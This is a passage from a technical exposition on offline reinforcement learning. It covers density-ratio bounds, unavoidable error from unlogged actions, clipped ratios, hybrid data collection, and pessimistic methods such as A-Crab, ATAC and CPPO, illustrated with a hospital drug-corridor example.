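The last factor, d^π(w^π > M), is the share of the policy's visits that fall on pairs with a ratio above M. The truncated norm is at most √M, so the right-hand side is finite for every policy and every log.

The same split works for a single step, with the state distributions at that step in place of d^π and μ. At step 20 with α = 0.9, any threshold between 1 and 127,000 separates the corridor from the exit state. The average of b under the guideline is then at most 0.88·‖b‖_{2,μ} + 0.12·V_max, compared with 124.5·‖b‖_{2,μ} without the split. If ‖b‖_{2,μ} is about V_max/√n, the split, which assumes an error of V_max throughout the corridor, gives the smaller bound until n reaches roughly a million. That is also how many logged patients are needed for one, on average, to reach step 20.

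When the second moment is finite, Markov's inequality again limits the share of visits with a ratio of M or more to at most E_μ[(w^π)²]/M. For α = 0.7 and M = 837, the bound is 0.2% and the true share is 0.08%. For α = 0.9 and M = 127,482, the bound is 12.16%, which matches the true share to two decimal places because almost all of the second moment comes from the corridor.

The best threshold depends on how quickly the written-off share shrinks as M grows. Suppose that the hospital readmits every patient who stops the drug at the start of the corridor, so that the process runs forever. In the long run, a patient under the guideline is at position k with probability (1 − α)α^k. The ratio has no upper limit if α exceeds β. Its second moment is

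(1 − α)² / [(1 − β)(1 − α²/β)] if α² < β,

and infinite otherwise. At α = 0.7 it equals 9. The share of visits with a ratio above M falls like M^(−δ), where δ = log(1/α)/log(α/β). This exponent is 1.06 at α = 0.7 and 0.18 at α = 0.9.

In *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, Mehrabi and Wager (2024) study ratios with tails of this kind. Their motivating example is a queue in which the new policy raises the arrival rate, so long queues become far more common than in the data. They truncate the weights in a doubly robust estimate. For a trajectory of length T and δ below 1, truncating at T^(1/(1+δ)) gives a mean squared error of order T^(−2δ/(1+δ)) if the preliminary ratio and value function estimates are accurate enough.

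In the readmission corridor, their condition for the squared error to fall at the usual rate of 1/T is exactly α² < β. At α = 0.9, the squared error falls like T^(−0.30), so halving the typical error takes a trajectory about 96 times as long, compared with 4 times at the usual rate. Hu and Wager prove that no estimator can achieve a better exponent for all processes with the same largest action ratio and the same rate of forgetting the past.

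Balancing the two terms of the threshold bound gives the same exponent. For δ below 1, the truncated second moment grows like M^(1−δ), while the written-off share falls like M^(−δ). With ‖b‖_{2,μ} of order V_max/√n, the best M is of order n^(1/(1+δ)), and the error is of order n^(−δ/(1+δ)). Bounding the error by V_max on every written-off visit is crude, but it does not worsen the rate.

### Two processes with the same log

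If π visits a set U of state-action pairs that are never logged (μ = 0), raising the threshold M still leaves a term of V_max · d^π(U)/(1 − γ) in the bound. This term does not depend on the sample size n.

No other method can remove this kind of error either, unless it knows something more about the process. Consider two processes with identical transitions and identical rewards on all logged pairs. On the pairs in U, the reward is always 0 in one process and always R_max in the other. Rows from U never occur, so both processes produce logs with the same distribution. Their returns J₀ and J₁ differ by

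J₁ − J₀ = R_max · d^π(U)/(1 − γ) = V_max · d^π(U).

Any estimate Ĵ computed from the log satisfies |Ĵ − J₀| + |Ĵ − J₁| ≥ V_max · d^π(U), by the triangle inequality. Since Ĵ has the same distribution in both processes, its expected error is at least ½V_max · d^π(U) in one of them. This bound doesn't depend on the sample size, so it holds even for an infinite log.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives an example with finitely many states, one of which the behaviour policy never reaches. The logged data do not determine the return of any policy that reaches this state with positive probability. The argument also applies to learning. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) uses models that differ only in the final rewards of two actions absent from the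 dataset, so an algorithm cannot tell from the data which action is better.

Further structure helps by ruling out one of the two processes. Suppose the mean reward in the corridor changes by at most 1% of R_max from one position to the next, and we can estimate it accurately from the log up to position 10. We then know the mean reward at position 20 to within 10% of R_max, although no logged patient got that far. Shared features can similarly provide information about unlogged pairs.

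*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) develops the smoothness assumption for single decisions. The estimate becomes an interval of possible returns, whose width depends on an assumed limit on how fast the mean reward can change. The analyst must supply this limit and cannot confirm it from the log where the log has no rows. The ends of the interval can also be hard to estimate. When patients have d measurements, the mean squared error for each end is at least of order n^(−2/(d+2)), and the proposed estimator achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. At this rate, halving the squared error with eight measurements takes 32 times as much data.

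### Leaving the support even once

The two processes above have the same transitions, so they understate the difficulty. If a state-action pair is missing from the log, both its reward and where it leads are unknown. After one unlogged action, the patient may return to logged states or never reach them again, and the log is equally consistent with both.

Let τ be the first step at which π takes an unlogged pair, and let

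L = E_π[γ^τ],

where γ^τ counts as 0 if π never leaves the support. L is the discounted probability of ever leaving. Now compare a process in which every unlogged pair leads to reward 0 forever with one in which it leads to reward R_max forever. Their returns differ by V_max · L, so the argument with the triangle inequality gives an unavoidable error of ½V_max · L.

The difference between L and d^π(U) can be large. Take β = 0, α = 0.9 and γ = 0.99. The guideline continues the drug on the first day with probability 0.9, and the log has no example of that, so L = 0.9. But patients who continue soon stop, and in the actual process they then enter the exit state, where the log has many patients, so only 9% of the guideline's discounted visits are to unlogged pairs. The unavoidable error is still 45% of V_max, because an analyst cannot tell from the log that these patients ever reach the exit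 state. Using the 9% share instead of L would understate the error as 4.5%.

L has the further advantage that the log determines it, given enough data. Everything π does before time τ involves logged pairs only. The share d^π(U) also depends on what happens after the first departure, which is the part the log leaves open. The two quantities satisfy

d^π(U) ≤ L ≤ d^π(U)/(1 − γ),

because visits to U cannot begin before τ, and the first such visit alone contributes (1 − γ)γ^τ to d^π(U).

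A small change to the telescoping argument removes the gap between the upper and lower bounds. Following the Bellman equation only as far as τ gives

J_f(π) − J(π) = E_π[Σ_{t<τ} γ^t b(s_t, a_t)] + E_π[γ^τ (f − Q^π)(s_τ, a_τ)].

The first term involves only covered pairs, so Cauchy–Schwarz applies to it as long as the visits before τ have a finite second moment relative to μ. If the analyst fixes f at V_max/2 on the unlogged pairs, the second term is at most ½V_max · L, which equals the unavoidable error. The threshold bound is much worse here because its last term is 0.09/(1 − 0.99) = 9 times V_max, while an estimate between 0 and V_max can be wrong by at most V_max.

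Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, use the same idea to learn a policy over H steps without any assumption on the data. They modify the process so that every pair missing from the log earns nothing and leads to a trap, where all later rewards are 0. The loss of their learned policy relative to the optimal one is at most a sampling error, which shrinks with more data, plus a constant. The constant is the sum, over the steps, of the probability that the optimal policy has already fallen into the trap. For the guideline with α = 0.9 and β = 0, the same sum over 20 steps is 18, while the expected number of visits to unlogged pairs is 8.7.

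The constant is at most H, the largest loss possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Yin and Wang point out that earlier bounds lack this property. For example, a 2020 bound by Yao Liu and colleagues has a constant term of V_max/(1 − γ) times the probability of insufficient coverage. Like the threshold bound, this term can exceed V_max. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) attributes the constant loss to the places that the optimal policy visits and the behaviour policy does not. That account is complete only if it also includes rewards earned after the policy returns to logged pairs, because an algorithm with no data on how to return to those pairs has no basis for predicting those rewards.

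In a finite log, it is hard to distinguish a policy that drifts from the data from one that leaves its support. With β = 0.5, the whole corridor lies in the support, but of 1,000 logged patients only about one reaches position 10, and the chance that any of them reaches position 20 is 0.1%. Yin and Wang require the number of episodes to exceed a multiple of 1 divided by the smallest positive probability in the data. For 20 steps of the corridor, that means millions of patients, so their guarantee applies only when the log almost certainly contains even the rare pairs.

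### Estimating a clipped ratio

Clipping replaces w^π with min(w^π, C) for some limit C. The clipped ratio is finite even where the data have no coverage, which makes it a possible target for estimation when w^π itself is not. Huang, Chen and Jiang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features*, clip at every step instead of once at the end. They start from the true distribution of starting states and repeat two operations:

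d̃_h = min(d̄_h, C · μ_h),

d̄_{h+1} = the state distribution one step later, when π̄ acts from d̃_h.

Here μ_h is the data distribution over states at step h, and π̄ is the policy with its action probabilities similarly clipped relative to the behaviour policy's. The total probability may fall below 1 because clipping removes probability where the data coverage is too thin.

The resulting distribution d̄_h never exceeds the true one, and it equals the true one if no ratio reaches its limit. Discarded patients do not reappear later. In the corridor with α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and C = 100, clipping of states begins at step 8, where the true ratio is 110. By step 20, clipping has removed 35% of the guideline's patients, although only 12% would still be in the corridor. The other removed patients would have stopped the drug by then, after passing through poorly covered positions, so the calculation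 counts them as missing for the same reason that L counts every departure.

The FORC algorithm estimates d̄_h by running a regression at each step. The regression uses the next state to predict the clipped ratio at the previous state times the clipped action ratio. Without clipping, this product could be arbitrarily large. Multiplying the prediction by an estimate of the data's density gives the new distribution. FORC also requires the behaviour policy's action probabilities and a set of density features, which are functions whose weighted sums can represent the state distributions. Such features exist when the transition matrix has low rank.

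With these inputs, FORC can estimate d̄_h to any desired accuracy from arbitrary data. The number of episodes it needs grows with the square of the sum of the clipping limits over the steps. A higher limit discards fewer patients but requires more data:

| Limit C at every step | Missing at step 20, α = 0.9 | Relative number of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 23% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 14% | 10,000 |

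At α = 0.7, clipping the ratio at 100 loses only 0.3% of the policy's visits. Clipping loses few visits when the ratio's second moment is small, but many when it is large, unless the limit is very high.

Huang and colleagues also separate the estimation error from the missing probability because the error in estimating d̄_h can have either sign, while the missing probability always has the same sign. When the two are tracked separately, each grows only by addition from one step to the next. When they instead tried to bound the distance from the estimate to the true distribution directly, in an algorithm that collects its own data, the error could grow by a factor of 1 + d at every step, where d is the rank of the transition matrix. Clipping only removes visits, so it also gives a lower bound on the return when rewards are non-negative, which pessimistic learning requires.

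### Filling the gaps with new data

*Harnessing Density Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning* uses clipping to measure coverage. Its clipped concentrability coefficient, for a limit c, is

CC_c(π) = E_{d^π}[min(w^π, c)].

The coefficient is the second moment of the ratio when there is no limit, and the limit keeps it at or below c for any policy. At step 20 of the corridor, with α = 0.9 and c = 100, the coefficient is 12.9, of which 12.2 comes from the corridor. It has the same value whether the doctors continue the drug half the time or never.

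The coefficient controls both parts of the threshold argument. Write w^π as the sum of min(w^π, c) and an excess. The second moment of the clipped ratio under μ is at most CC_c(π), because one of its two factors min(w^π, c) is at most w^π. The excess matters only where w^π is above c, and Markov's inequality bounds the share of such visits by CC_c(π)/c. Therefore

|E_{d^π}[b]| ≤ √CC_c(π) · ‖b‖_{2,μ} + V_max · CC_c(π)/c.

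This holds even when the ratio is infinite, but the lower bound from the two processes still applies when the log is fixed. If π leaves the support, CC_c(π) grows in proportion to c, and the last term never vanishes.

This problem can disappear if the hospital is allowed to collect new data. In hybrid reinforcement learning, an algorithm starts from a log but can also try out policies. In the corridor example, if 100 new patients follow the guideline with α = 0.9, about 12 of them reach step 20. The doctors' log would need about 13 million patients to include as many who reach that step. Once half of the combined data come from the guideline, the guideline's density ratio is at most 2 everywhere, however poor the original log was.

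When the policy to try isn't known in advance, the H2O procedure from the same paper uses an offline algorithm to choose it. Each round, H2O runs the offline algorithm on a mixture of logged and new data, tries the resulting policy for one episode, and adds that episode to the data. At the end, it picks one of these policies at random. The log must cover the optimal policy, and the new episodes add the coverage it lacks for the policies learned along the way.

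The guarantee holds because the policies can't keep reaching new gaps in the data forever. The gap in each round can be measured by the ratio of the current policy's distribution to the sum of the distributions of all policies so far, including the current one, averaged over the current policy's visits. If every round uses the same policy, these averages are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, which add up to about log T over T rounds. If the policies change, the sum is at most of order C_cov · log T, where C_cov is the coverability of the process. Large gaps are rare when coverability is small, because every visit to a poorly covered state-action pair also adds data about it.

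For a version of MABO with clipped weights and a penalty on their squared size, this leads to a concrete sample size. Suppose that the total reward per episode is between 0 and 1, and that the largest density ratio of the optimal policy relative to the log is C⋆. A loss of at most ε then requires on the order of

H² (C_cov + C⋆) · log(|F||W|/δ) / ε²

episodes, up to further logarithmic factors. F must contain Q*, and W must contain the density ratios of all candidate policies relative to the mixed data. The paper calls this combination HyGLOW. A companion algorithm, GLOW, works without any log and needs a similar number of episodes, but it has to search for the most optimistic value function consistent with the data, which is computationally hard. FQI can also serve as the offline algorithm in H2O, although neither it nor MABO protects against overestimation.

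H2O finds overestimated actions by trying them. In the 51-armed bandit, it would try bad arms that happened to have one good reward in the log, and further trials would usually lower their estimates. In a hospital, each of those trials would be a treatment given to a patient. The bound limits the average loss over all rounds, so it does little to limit the loss of the first few policies.

New data also help only if they fill gaps that matter where the policy will be used. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) considers a log from a different environment. In its example with three arms, the log contains only the third arm, which is best in the log's environment, but the first arm is best in the new one. The log covers the optimal policy of its own environment perfectly but has no data on the two arms that the learner still has to compare. Over K episodes, the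 total loss from exploring remains of order √K, however large the log is.

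## Pessimistic learning when only one good policy is covered

A pessimistic algorithm ranks policies by a lower bound on their returns instead of an estimate. Policies with little data have wide error margins and therefore low bounds, so a few rows with high rewards by chance rarely make such a policy rank first.

In the bandit with 51 arms, let r̂(a) be the average reward of arm a over its n_a rows and r(a) its true mean. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded rewards strays from its mean, all K arms satisfy |r̂(a) − r(a)| ≤ u(a) with probability at least 1 − δ, where

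u(a) = √(log(2K/δ) / (2n_a)).

The algorithm picks the arm â with the highest lower bound r̂(a) − u(a). Then for every arm a,

r(a) − r(â) ≤ r(a) − [r̂(â) − u(â)], since r(â) is at least its lower bound,

≤ r(a) − [r̂(a) − u(a)], since no arm has a higher lower bound than â,

≤ 2u(a), since r(a) is at most r̂(a) + u(a).

The margin of the chosen arm, u(â), drops out, so it doesn't matter how often the log contains that arm. With δ = 5%, the margin is 0.06 for the good arm with 1,000 rows and 1.95 for an arm with one row. The good arm's lower bound is about 0.54, while a bad arm whose only reward was 1 has a lower bound of −0.95, so the algorithm picks the good arm.

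The guarantee is useful only for comparisons with arms that the log covers well. If one of the single-row arms had a true mean of 0.9, the algorithm would still choose the arm with a mean of 0.6, and the bound of 3.9 on its loss would be too large to be useful. For a policy π that always picks arm a, the second moment of the density ratio w^π is 1/μ(a), and u(a) is proportional to ‖w^π‖_{2,μ}/√n. The bound on the loss therefore depends on the L2 norm of the density ratio for the comparison policy alone.

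The same argument works for any problem in which we have a lower bound Ĵ(π) ≤ J(π) for every candidate, as Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, show in one chain of inequalities. If π̂ maximises Ĵ, then

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π) − Ĵ(π) for every π.

In the performance-difference bound for MSBO, pessimism removes the bracketed term for how much the algorithm overvalues its own policy, leaving only the error in evaluating the comparison policy. Zhu and colleagues trace the sup-norm form of single-policy coverage, which requires a bounded ‖w^π‖_∞ for the comparison policy, to a 2021 paper by Rashidinejad and colleagues on problems small enough to treat each state-action pair separately.

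### Value functions consistent with the log

With many states and several steps, there are no row counts from which to set the margins. Bellman-consistent pessimism, a method that Tengyang Xie and colleagues published in 2021, uses the function class instead. For each policy π, it keeps every f in F whose corrected Bellman loss is below a threshold of order V_max² log(|F||Π|/δ)/n. It then estimates the value of π as the smallest J_f(π) among the kept functions. Under Bellman completeness, the threshold is high enough to keep Q^π, so this estimate is at most J(π).

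Write f_π for the function that attains it. The telescoping lemma and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ E_{d^π}[T^π f_π − f_π]/(1 − γ) ≤ ‖w^π‖_{2,μ} · ‖f_π − T^π f_π‖_{2,μ} / (1 − γ).

This is the central bound for evaluation, applied to the comparison policy only. Xie and colleagues' coefficient is the largest ratio, over functions in F, of the mean squared Bellman error under d^π to that under μ. It can be small when F is simple, but Zhu and colleagues show that it equals the sup norm of d^π/μ once F is rich enough.

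Suppose that in the toy clinic an ill patient can receive drug A, which leads to "recovered" and is worth 1, or drug B, which leads to "stable", a state that earns ½ at every step. With γ = ½, drug B is worth ½. The log contains both drugs and the "stable" state but no rows from "recovered". Since "recovered" could be worth anything from 0 to 2, drug A could be worth anything from 0 to 1. Its pessimistic value is 0, so the algorithm chooses drug B. This choice is worth ½ less than the policy of giving drug A, which the log doesn't fully cover, and the same as the policy of giving drug B, which it does. An algorithm that chose drug A would have earned nothing if "recovered" had earned nothing.

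This method's weakness is that it is hard to compute, because it must search over policies and, for each policy, over the functions that satisfy a constraint on the squared Bellman error. Zhu and colleagues classify it as intractable.

### The actor and the critic in A-Crab

A-Crab, the algorithm that Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the constraint with a penalty. It belongs to the actor-critic family, in which one component, the actor, improves a policy while the other, the critic, evaluates it. In what follows, returns carry the factor 1 − γ, as in their paper, and μ is the visitation distribution of a behaviour policy π_b. The algorithm uses two quantities:

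Gain(π, f) = E_μ[f(s, π) − f(s, a)],

Err(π, f) = max_{w∈W} |E_μ[w(s, a) · (f − T^π f)(s, a)]|.

Gain compares the actions of π with the logged actions at the logged states, using f to value both. If f = Q^π, it is exactly J(π) − J(π_b). Err is the loss of MQL without its factor 1/(1 − γ). The critic and the actor solve

f^π = argmin_{f∈F} [Gain(π, f) + β · Err(π, f)],

π̂ = argmax_{π∈Π} Gain(π, f^π).

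For each policy π, the critic chooses a function that makes π compare badly with the doctors while keeping the weighted Bellman errors small. The actor then chooses the policy that compares best when each is judged by the function chosen against it. Copying the doctors has a gain of 0 under any function, so the actor departs from the logged behaviour only for a policy whose gain is still positive under the critic's function. A-Crab takes this relative form of pessimism from ATAC (adversarially trained actor critic), a 2022 algorithm by Cheng and colleagues.

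When the log is finite, averages over its rows replace both expectations. As in MQL, the critic needs no helper class, and F need not be Bellman complete.

Solving for the best policy directly would be hard, so A-Crab proceeds in K rounds. It starts with a policy that chooses all actions equally often. In round k the critic finds f_k for the current policy, and the actor shifts probability towards actions with high values:

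π_{k+1}(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) · exp(η f_k(s, a)), with η = √(log|A| / (2V_max² K)).

The steps are small because the critic changes with every new policy, and an actor that always switched fully to the action the critic rates highest could swing back and forth. The algorithm outputs one of the K policies at random. The actor's average shortfall against any fixed policy π, measured by the critics' functions and written ε_opt, is of order V_max√(log|A|/K).

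### A-Crab's guarantee and its proof

The theorem assumes that F contains Q^π for every candidate policy and that W contains the constant function 1. Let C be the largest L2 norm of any function in W, and B the largest weight. For every policy π in Π whose density ratio w^π belongs to W, A-Crab with β = 2 satisfies

J(π) − J(π̄) ≲ V_max · C · √(ℓ/n) + V_max · B · ℓ/n + ε_opt, where ℓ = log(|F||Π||W|/δ),

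with probability at least 1 − δ. Here π̄ is the algorithm's output. Removing the factor 1 − γ from the returns turns the leading term into the V_max/(1 − γ) of the central bound. If F contains the value functions only approximately, with a mean squared Bellman error of at most ε_F under every candidate's visits, the bound grows by a multiple of C√ε_F.

The proof starts from an identity that holds for any function f:

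J(π) − J(π̂) = E_μ[f − T^π̂ f] + E_{d^π}[T^π̂ f − f] + E_{d^π}[f(s, π) − f(s, π̂)] + Gain(π̂, f) − Gain(π̂, Q^π̂).

We can check the identity by adding its terms. The two averages under d^π add up to J(π) minus the starting value (1 − γ)E[f(s₀, π̂)]. The average Bellman error under μ plus Gain(π̂, f) equals the same starting value minus J(π_b). Together these sums equal J(π) − J(π_b), and subtracting Gain(π̂, Q^π̂) = J(π̂) − J(π_b) leaves J(π) − J(π̂), which is the left-hand side.

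Now let f be the critic's choice. The Bellman error under μ is at most Err(π̂, f), because W contains the constant 1. The Bellman error under d^π is also at most Err(π̂, f), because W contains w^π. Together they contribute at most 2 · Err(π̂, f), which explains the choice β = 2. The critic preferred f to Q^π̂, whose Bellman error is zero everywhere, so with unlimited data

Gain(π̂, f) + 2 · Err(π̂, f) ≤ Gain(π̂, Q^π̂).

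All the terms except the actor's shortfall therefore sum to at most 0. The density ratio of the learned policy never appears. With a finite log, Bernstein's inequality bounds the sampling error as it did for MQL, and this gives the terms with C and B.

Although the data need to cover only a single policy, C depends on the whole class W. If the analyst knew w^π and included only w^π and the constant 1 in W, C would be ‖w^π‖_{2,μ}. An analyst who doesn't know w^π must choose a broader class, and the most uneven weights in that class then determine C. MABO also depends on W in this way, but it requires W to represent the ratio of every candidate policy.

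The number of policies in ℓ can also grow with K. Each policy in the run depends on all the critic's earlier functions, so a class Π that contains every policy the run could produce can have up to |F|^K members. The leading term then grows like √(K·log|F|/n), while ε_opt shrinks like 1/√K. With K near √n, both are of order n^(−1/4). The full rate of n^(−1/2) requires a policy class whose complexity does not grow this way. A linear F gives such a class, for instance, because the policies depend on the earlier functions only through their sum, which is also linear. Uehara and Sun raise a related concern about pessimistic methods based on value functions, whose bounds contain log|Π| and so rule out unrestricted policy classes.

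A second theorem compares A-Crab's policy with the doctors' policy, π_b. When π = π_b, the two Bellman errors in the identity are averages over the same distribution, so they cancel. If F contains the required value functions, A-Crab's loss relative to π_b is then at most of order (β + 1) times the sampling error, plus ε_opt, for any β ≥ 0. A badly chosen β may prevent the algorithm from finding a much better policy, but with enough data and rounds the result will not be much worse than current practice unless β grows as fast as √n.

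### Why ATAC can be slower

ATAC's critic penalises the corrected squared Bellman error instead of Err. Its published guarantee uses β of order n^(2/3) and bounds the error at order n^(−1/3). Zhu and colleagues construct a two-armed bandit in which ATAC, with this β, has an error of this order.

Take n = 1,000,000 and β = 10,000. A standard drug always gives a reward of 0.51. A second drug gives 0 or 1 with equal probability and accounts for 1% of the rows. F contains the true values and a rival function that values the standard drug correctly but the second at 0.52. In about 0.14% of logs, the second drug's average reward is at least 0.515, three standard errors above the truth, and the rival has a slightly lower mean squared error than the true values. At 0.515 the difference is 0.000002, which becomes 0.02 when multiplied by β. Switching to the rival also raises the estimated gain of always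 giving the second drug by 0.0198, which the critic is designed to keep low. The 0.02 reduction in the penalty is larger, so the critic selects the rival, the actor chooses the second drug, and the loss is 0.01, or n^(−1/3).

The construction scales with n so that the probability of this mistake does not shrink as n grows. That probability is small, but it rules out a guarantee of order n^(−1/2) that holds with, say, 99.9% probability. A-Crab chooses correctly from the same log when β = 2 and W contains the constant 1 and the standard drug's ratio. Its penalty falls by only 0.0002 when the critic switches to the rival, far less than the 0.0198.

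A rough calculation suggests that the slow rate comes from the size of β, not from squaring the Bellman error, as Zhu and colleagues claim. Suppose the critic's function has a root-mean-square Bellman error of x over the logged data, and let c be the L2 norm of the comparison policy's ratio. Up to constants, the loss it can cause is cx − βx², which never exceeds c²/(4β). Errors in estimating the squared loss add about βV_max²ℓ/n. The sum is smallest when β is of order √n, which makes it of order c · V_max√(ℓ/n), the same rate as A-Crab's. The counterexample is consistent with this, since it requires β to grow faster than √n. In the example above, β = 1,000 would reduce the rival's advantage from 0.02 to 0.002, too little to mislead the critic. ATAC would still need Bellman completeness, which A-Crab avoids but needs a weight class instead.

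### A-Crab on simulated robots

Zhu and colleagues compared A-Crab with ATAC, which they regarded in 2023 as the state of the art on several tasks in D4RL, a public collection of logs from simulated tasks. They used four datasets for each of three walking or hopping robots. The data came from random actions, a medium-quality policy, that policy's training history, or a mixture of medium and expert behaviour. They ran each algorithm on each dataset with eight random seeds and plotted the means and standard deviations as learning curves. The paper highlights three datasets on which A-Crab had higher returns and varied less between runs: walker2d-random, halfcheetah-medium-replay and hopper-medium-expert. A-Crab also varied less than ATAC in most of the other settings.

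These runs say little about the L2 theorem, because the implementation departs from it in two ways. Finding the worst weight function in a general class is expensive, so the code lets W contain every function with values between 0 and a constant C_∞. The maximum then has a closed form:

C_∞ · max{average of the positive discrepancies, average size of the negative ones},

where both averages run over all rows and a discrepancy is f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π). This expression always lies between half of C_∞ times the mean absolute discrepancy and the whole of it. Positive and negative errors therefore largely stop cancelling, although such cancellation was the point of using an average. A limit on the largest weight also replaces the limit on the L2 norm. The constant C_∞ itself belongs to the class, so the largest L2 norm in W is as large as the largest weight.

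The code also keeps ATAC's squared penalty and adds the new term to it. Zhu and colleagues found that this combination worked better and conjecture that the squared penalty is easier to optimise. They took β from ATAC's settings and chose C_∞ for each dataset from eight values between 1 and 200, so A-Crab had one more tuned constant than ATAC. They chose C_∞ = 1 on five of the twelve datasets. A density ratio averages 1 over the data, so a ratio that never exceeds 1 must equal 1 everywhere, which is the behaviour policy's ratio. On those five datasets, the theorem would at best guarantee a policy about as good as the behaviour policy. C_∞ seems to have set the strength of an additional penalty, and the improvement over ATAC is evidence for that penalty.

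### The price of other routes

Uehara and Sun apply pessimism to models of the environment. Their algorithm, CPPO, starts with a class M of candidate transition probabilities, fits one by maximum likelihood and keeps all the models close to it on the logged pairs. It then chooses the policy with the best return under the least favourable of these models. If M contains the true transition probabilities and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss relative to any comparison policy π is at most of order

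(1 − γ)^(−2) · √(C_π · log(|M|/δ) / n).

In the main version, C_π is the largest ratio, over models in M, of squared prediction error under d^π to squared prediction error under μ. It never exceeds the largest density ratio. A remark gives an L2 alternative that replaces C_π under the square root with the norm ‖w^π‖_{2,μ}, but the Cauchy–Schwarz argument justifies using the second moment, E_μ[(w^π)²], there instead. For example, if a policy always visits a state-action pair that makes up 1% of the n rows, the error in estimating that pair's transition probabilities is of order 1/√(0.01n) = 10/√n. The second moment is 100, which gives this rate when placed under the root, whereas the norm is 10 and would give only about 3.2/√n.

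CPPO needs neither Bellman completeness nor density ratios, and its bound does not depend on the number of policies, so it also covers policies that use the patient's whole history. But the model class must predict every recorded measurement correctly, including those irrelevant to treatment. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* that this requirement is stronger than completeness, because a correct model class yields complete classes of value functions. According to Zhu and colleagues, searching for the least favourable model is also intractable in general.

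Zhan and colleagues wanted the weakest assumptions on the function classes. They treat the visitation distribution d as the unknown and maximise the average reward under d, subject to the condition that visits flow consistently from state to state. A function v(s) enforces this condition as a Lagrange multiplier. Writing w = d/μ gives

max_{w≥0} min_v (1 − γ)E_{s∼d₀}[v(s)] + E_μ[w · (r + γv(s′) − v(s))] − α · E_μ[h(w)].

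The last term uses a strongly convex function h to keep the policy close to the data. If h(w) = w²/2, this term is α/2 times the second moment of the ratio. To compute the learned policy, the analyst multiplies the behaviour policy's action probabilities by the fitted weights and rescales the products to sum to 1. This requires knowing or estimating the behaviour policy's probabilities.

Without the penalty, the method can fail even with unlimited data. In one of Zhan and colleagues' examples, two actions at the start lead to states B and C, which are both worth 1 if the agent acts optimally there. In C, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0, but the log contains only B and not C. The correct value function is 1 at both states, so it provides no reason to avoid C, and the algorithm may go there without knowing which action to take. A positive α gives the problem a unique best ratio, which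 the fitted weights must approach.

The classes only need to contain the optimal v and the optimal w of the penalised problem. The condition on w matters because realizable value functions alone are not enough, even under good coverage. However, the error shrinks slowly as n grows. Sampling error in the objective is of order n^(−1/2), and strong convexity turns it into an error of order n^(−1/4)/√α in the weights. The penalty adds an error of up to α/2 times the chi-squared divergence of the optimal policy from the data. These two errors balance when α is of order n^(−1/6), so the total error is also of order n^(−1/6), and halving it takes 64 times as much data.

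This guarantee measures coverage in the sup norm and requires it for both the optimal policy and the penalised one. In a variant, the analyst limits the weights to a chosen maximum and compares the learned policy with the best policy whose weights stay within that limit.

| Method | What the function classes must contain | Coverage in the published guarantee | Error after n rows |
|---|---|---|---|
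| Bellman-consistent pessimism | Q^π and T^π f for every candidate π and every f in F | Ratio of squared Bellman errors | n^(−1/2) |
| ATAC | Q^π and T^π f for every candidate π and every f in F | Ratio of squared Bellman errors | n^(−1/3) |
| A-Crab | Q^π for every candidate π; w^π for the comparison policy | Largest L2 norm in W, and the largest weight in a smaller term | n^(−1/2), plus the actor's shortfall |
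| CPPO | The true transition probabilities | Ratio of squared model errors, or the second moment | n^(−1/2) |
| Primal-dual method | Optimal v and w of the penalised problem | Sup norm for two policies | n^(−1/6) |

### Averaging over models instead of assuming the worst

A pessimistic algorithm never tries an action that is missing from the log, even if the logged actions are poor. Ni, Derman and colleagues propose a Bayesian alternative in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2026, first released in December 2025). It keeps a probability distribution (the posterior) over models that fit the log and maximises the average return over this distribution. The policy may depend on everything it has observed since deployment, so it can test an unfamiliar action and drop it if the results are bad.

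Their example is a two-armed bandit with 100 pulls at deployment. The log contains only pulls of the first arm, which succeeds half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always pulls that arm, while the Bayesian agent tries the other arm briefly and then settles on the better one. Ten trial pulls yield three fewer successes on average if the unseen arm succeeds 20% of the time, but switching to it gains almost thirty if it succeeds 80% of the time.

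Ni and colleagues also define a weaker notion of coverage. For a model m, let e_m(π) be its mean squared error, in total variation distance, over the pairs that π visits in m, and e_m(μ) the same error over the log. A pessimistic analysis uses the largest ratio e_m(π)/e_m(μ) over all plausible models. The Bayesian coefficient averages first:

C_Bayes(π) = E_m[e_m(π)] / E_m[e_m(μ)], with m drawn from the posterior.

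The Bayesian coefficient is never larger than the worst-case ratio and can be finite when that ratio is infinite. Suppose the posterior assigns 90% probability to a model with a squared error of 0.01 everywhere, and 10% to a model that is exact on the log but has a squared error of 0.5 along the policy's path. The worst-case ratio is infinite because the second model's error on the log is 0. The Bayesian coefficient is 0.059/0.009 ≈ 6.6.

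Even with a finite coefficient, more data may not remove the error. If more rows reduce the first model's squared error to 0.0001 and leave the 10% probability unchanged, the coefficient rises to about 557. The average squared error along the policy's path, which is the coefficient times the average over the log, falls only from 0.059 to 0.050. The new rows contain nothing about the unlogged part of the path, so the lower bound for policies that leave the support still applies.

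Ni and colleagues' practical algorithm, NEUBAY, approximates the posterior with 100 neural-network models and trains a policy with memory on simulated trajectories. Each trajectory continues until the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the log. Long trajectories proved essential because they reduce the weight of the estimated value for the remaining future, which is added at the end of each trajectory and is prone to overestimation. After H steps, this weight is γ^H. At γ = 0.99, it is 53% after 64 steps and 0.6% after 512. When Ni and colleagues stopped trajectories at a smaller difference between predictions, the average score on twelve D4RL locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the estimated values were far too high.

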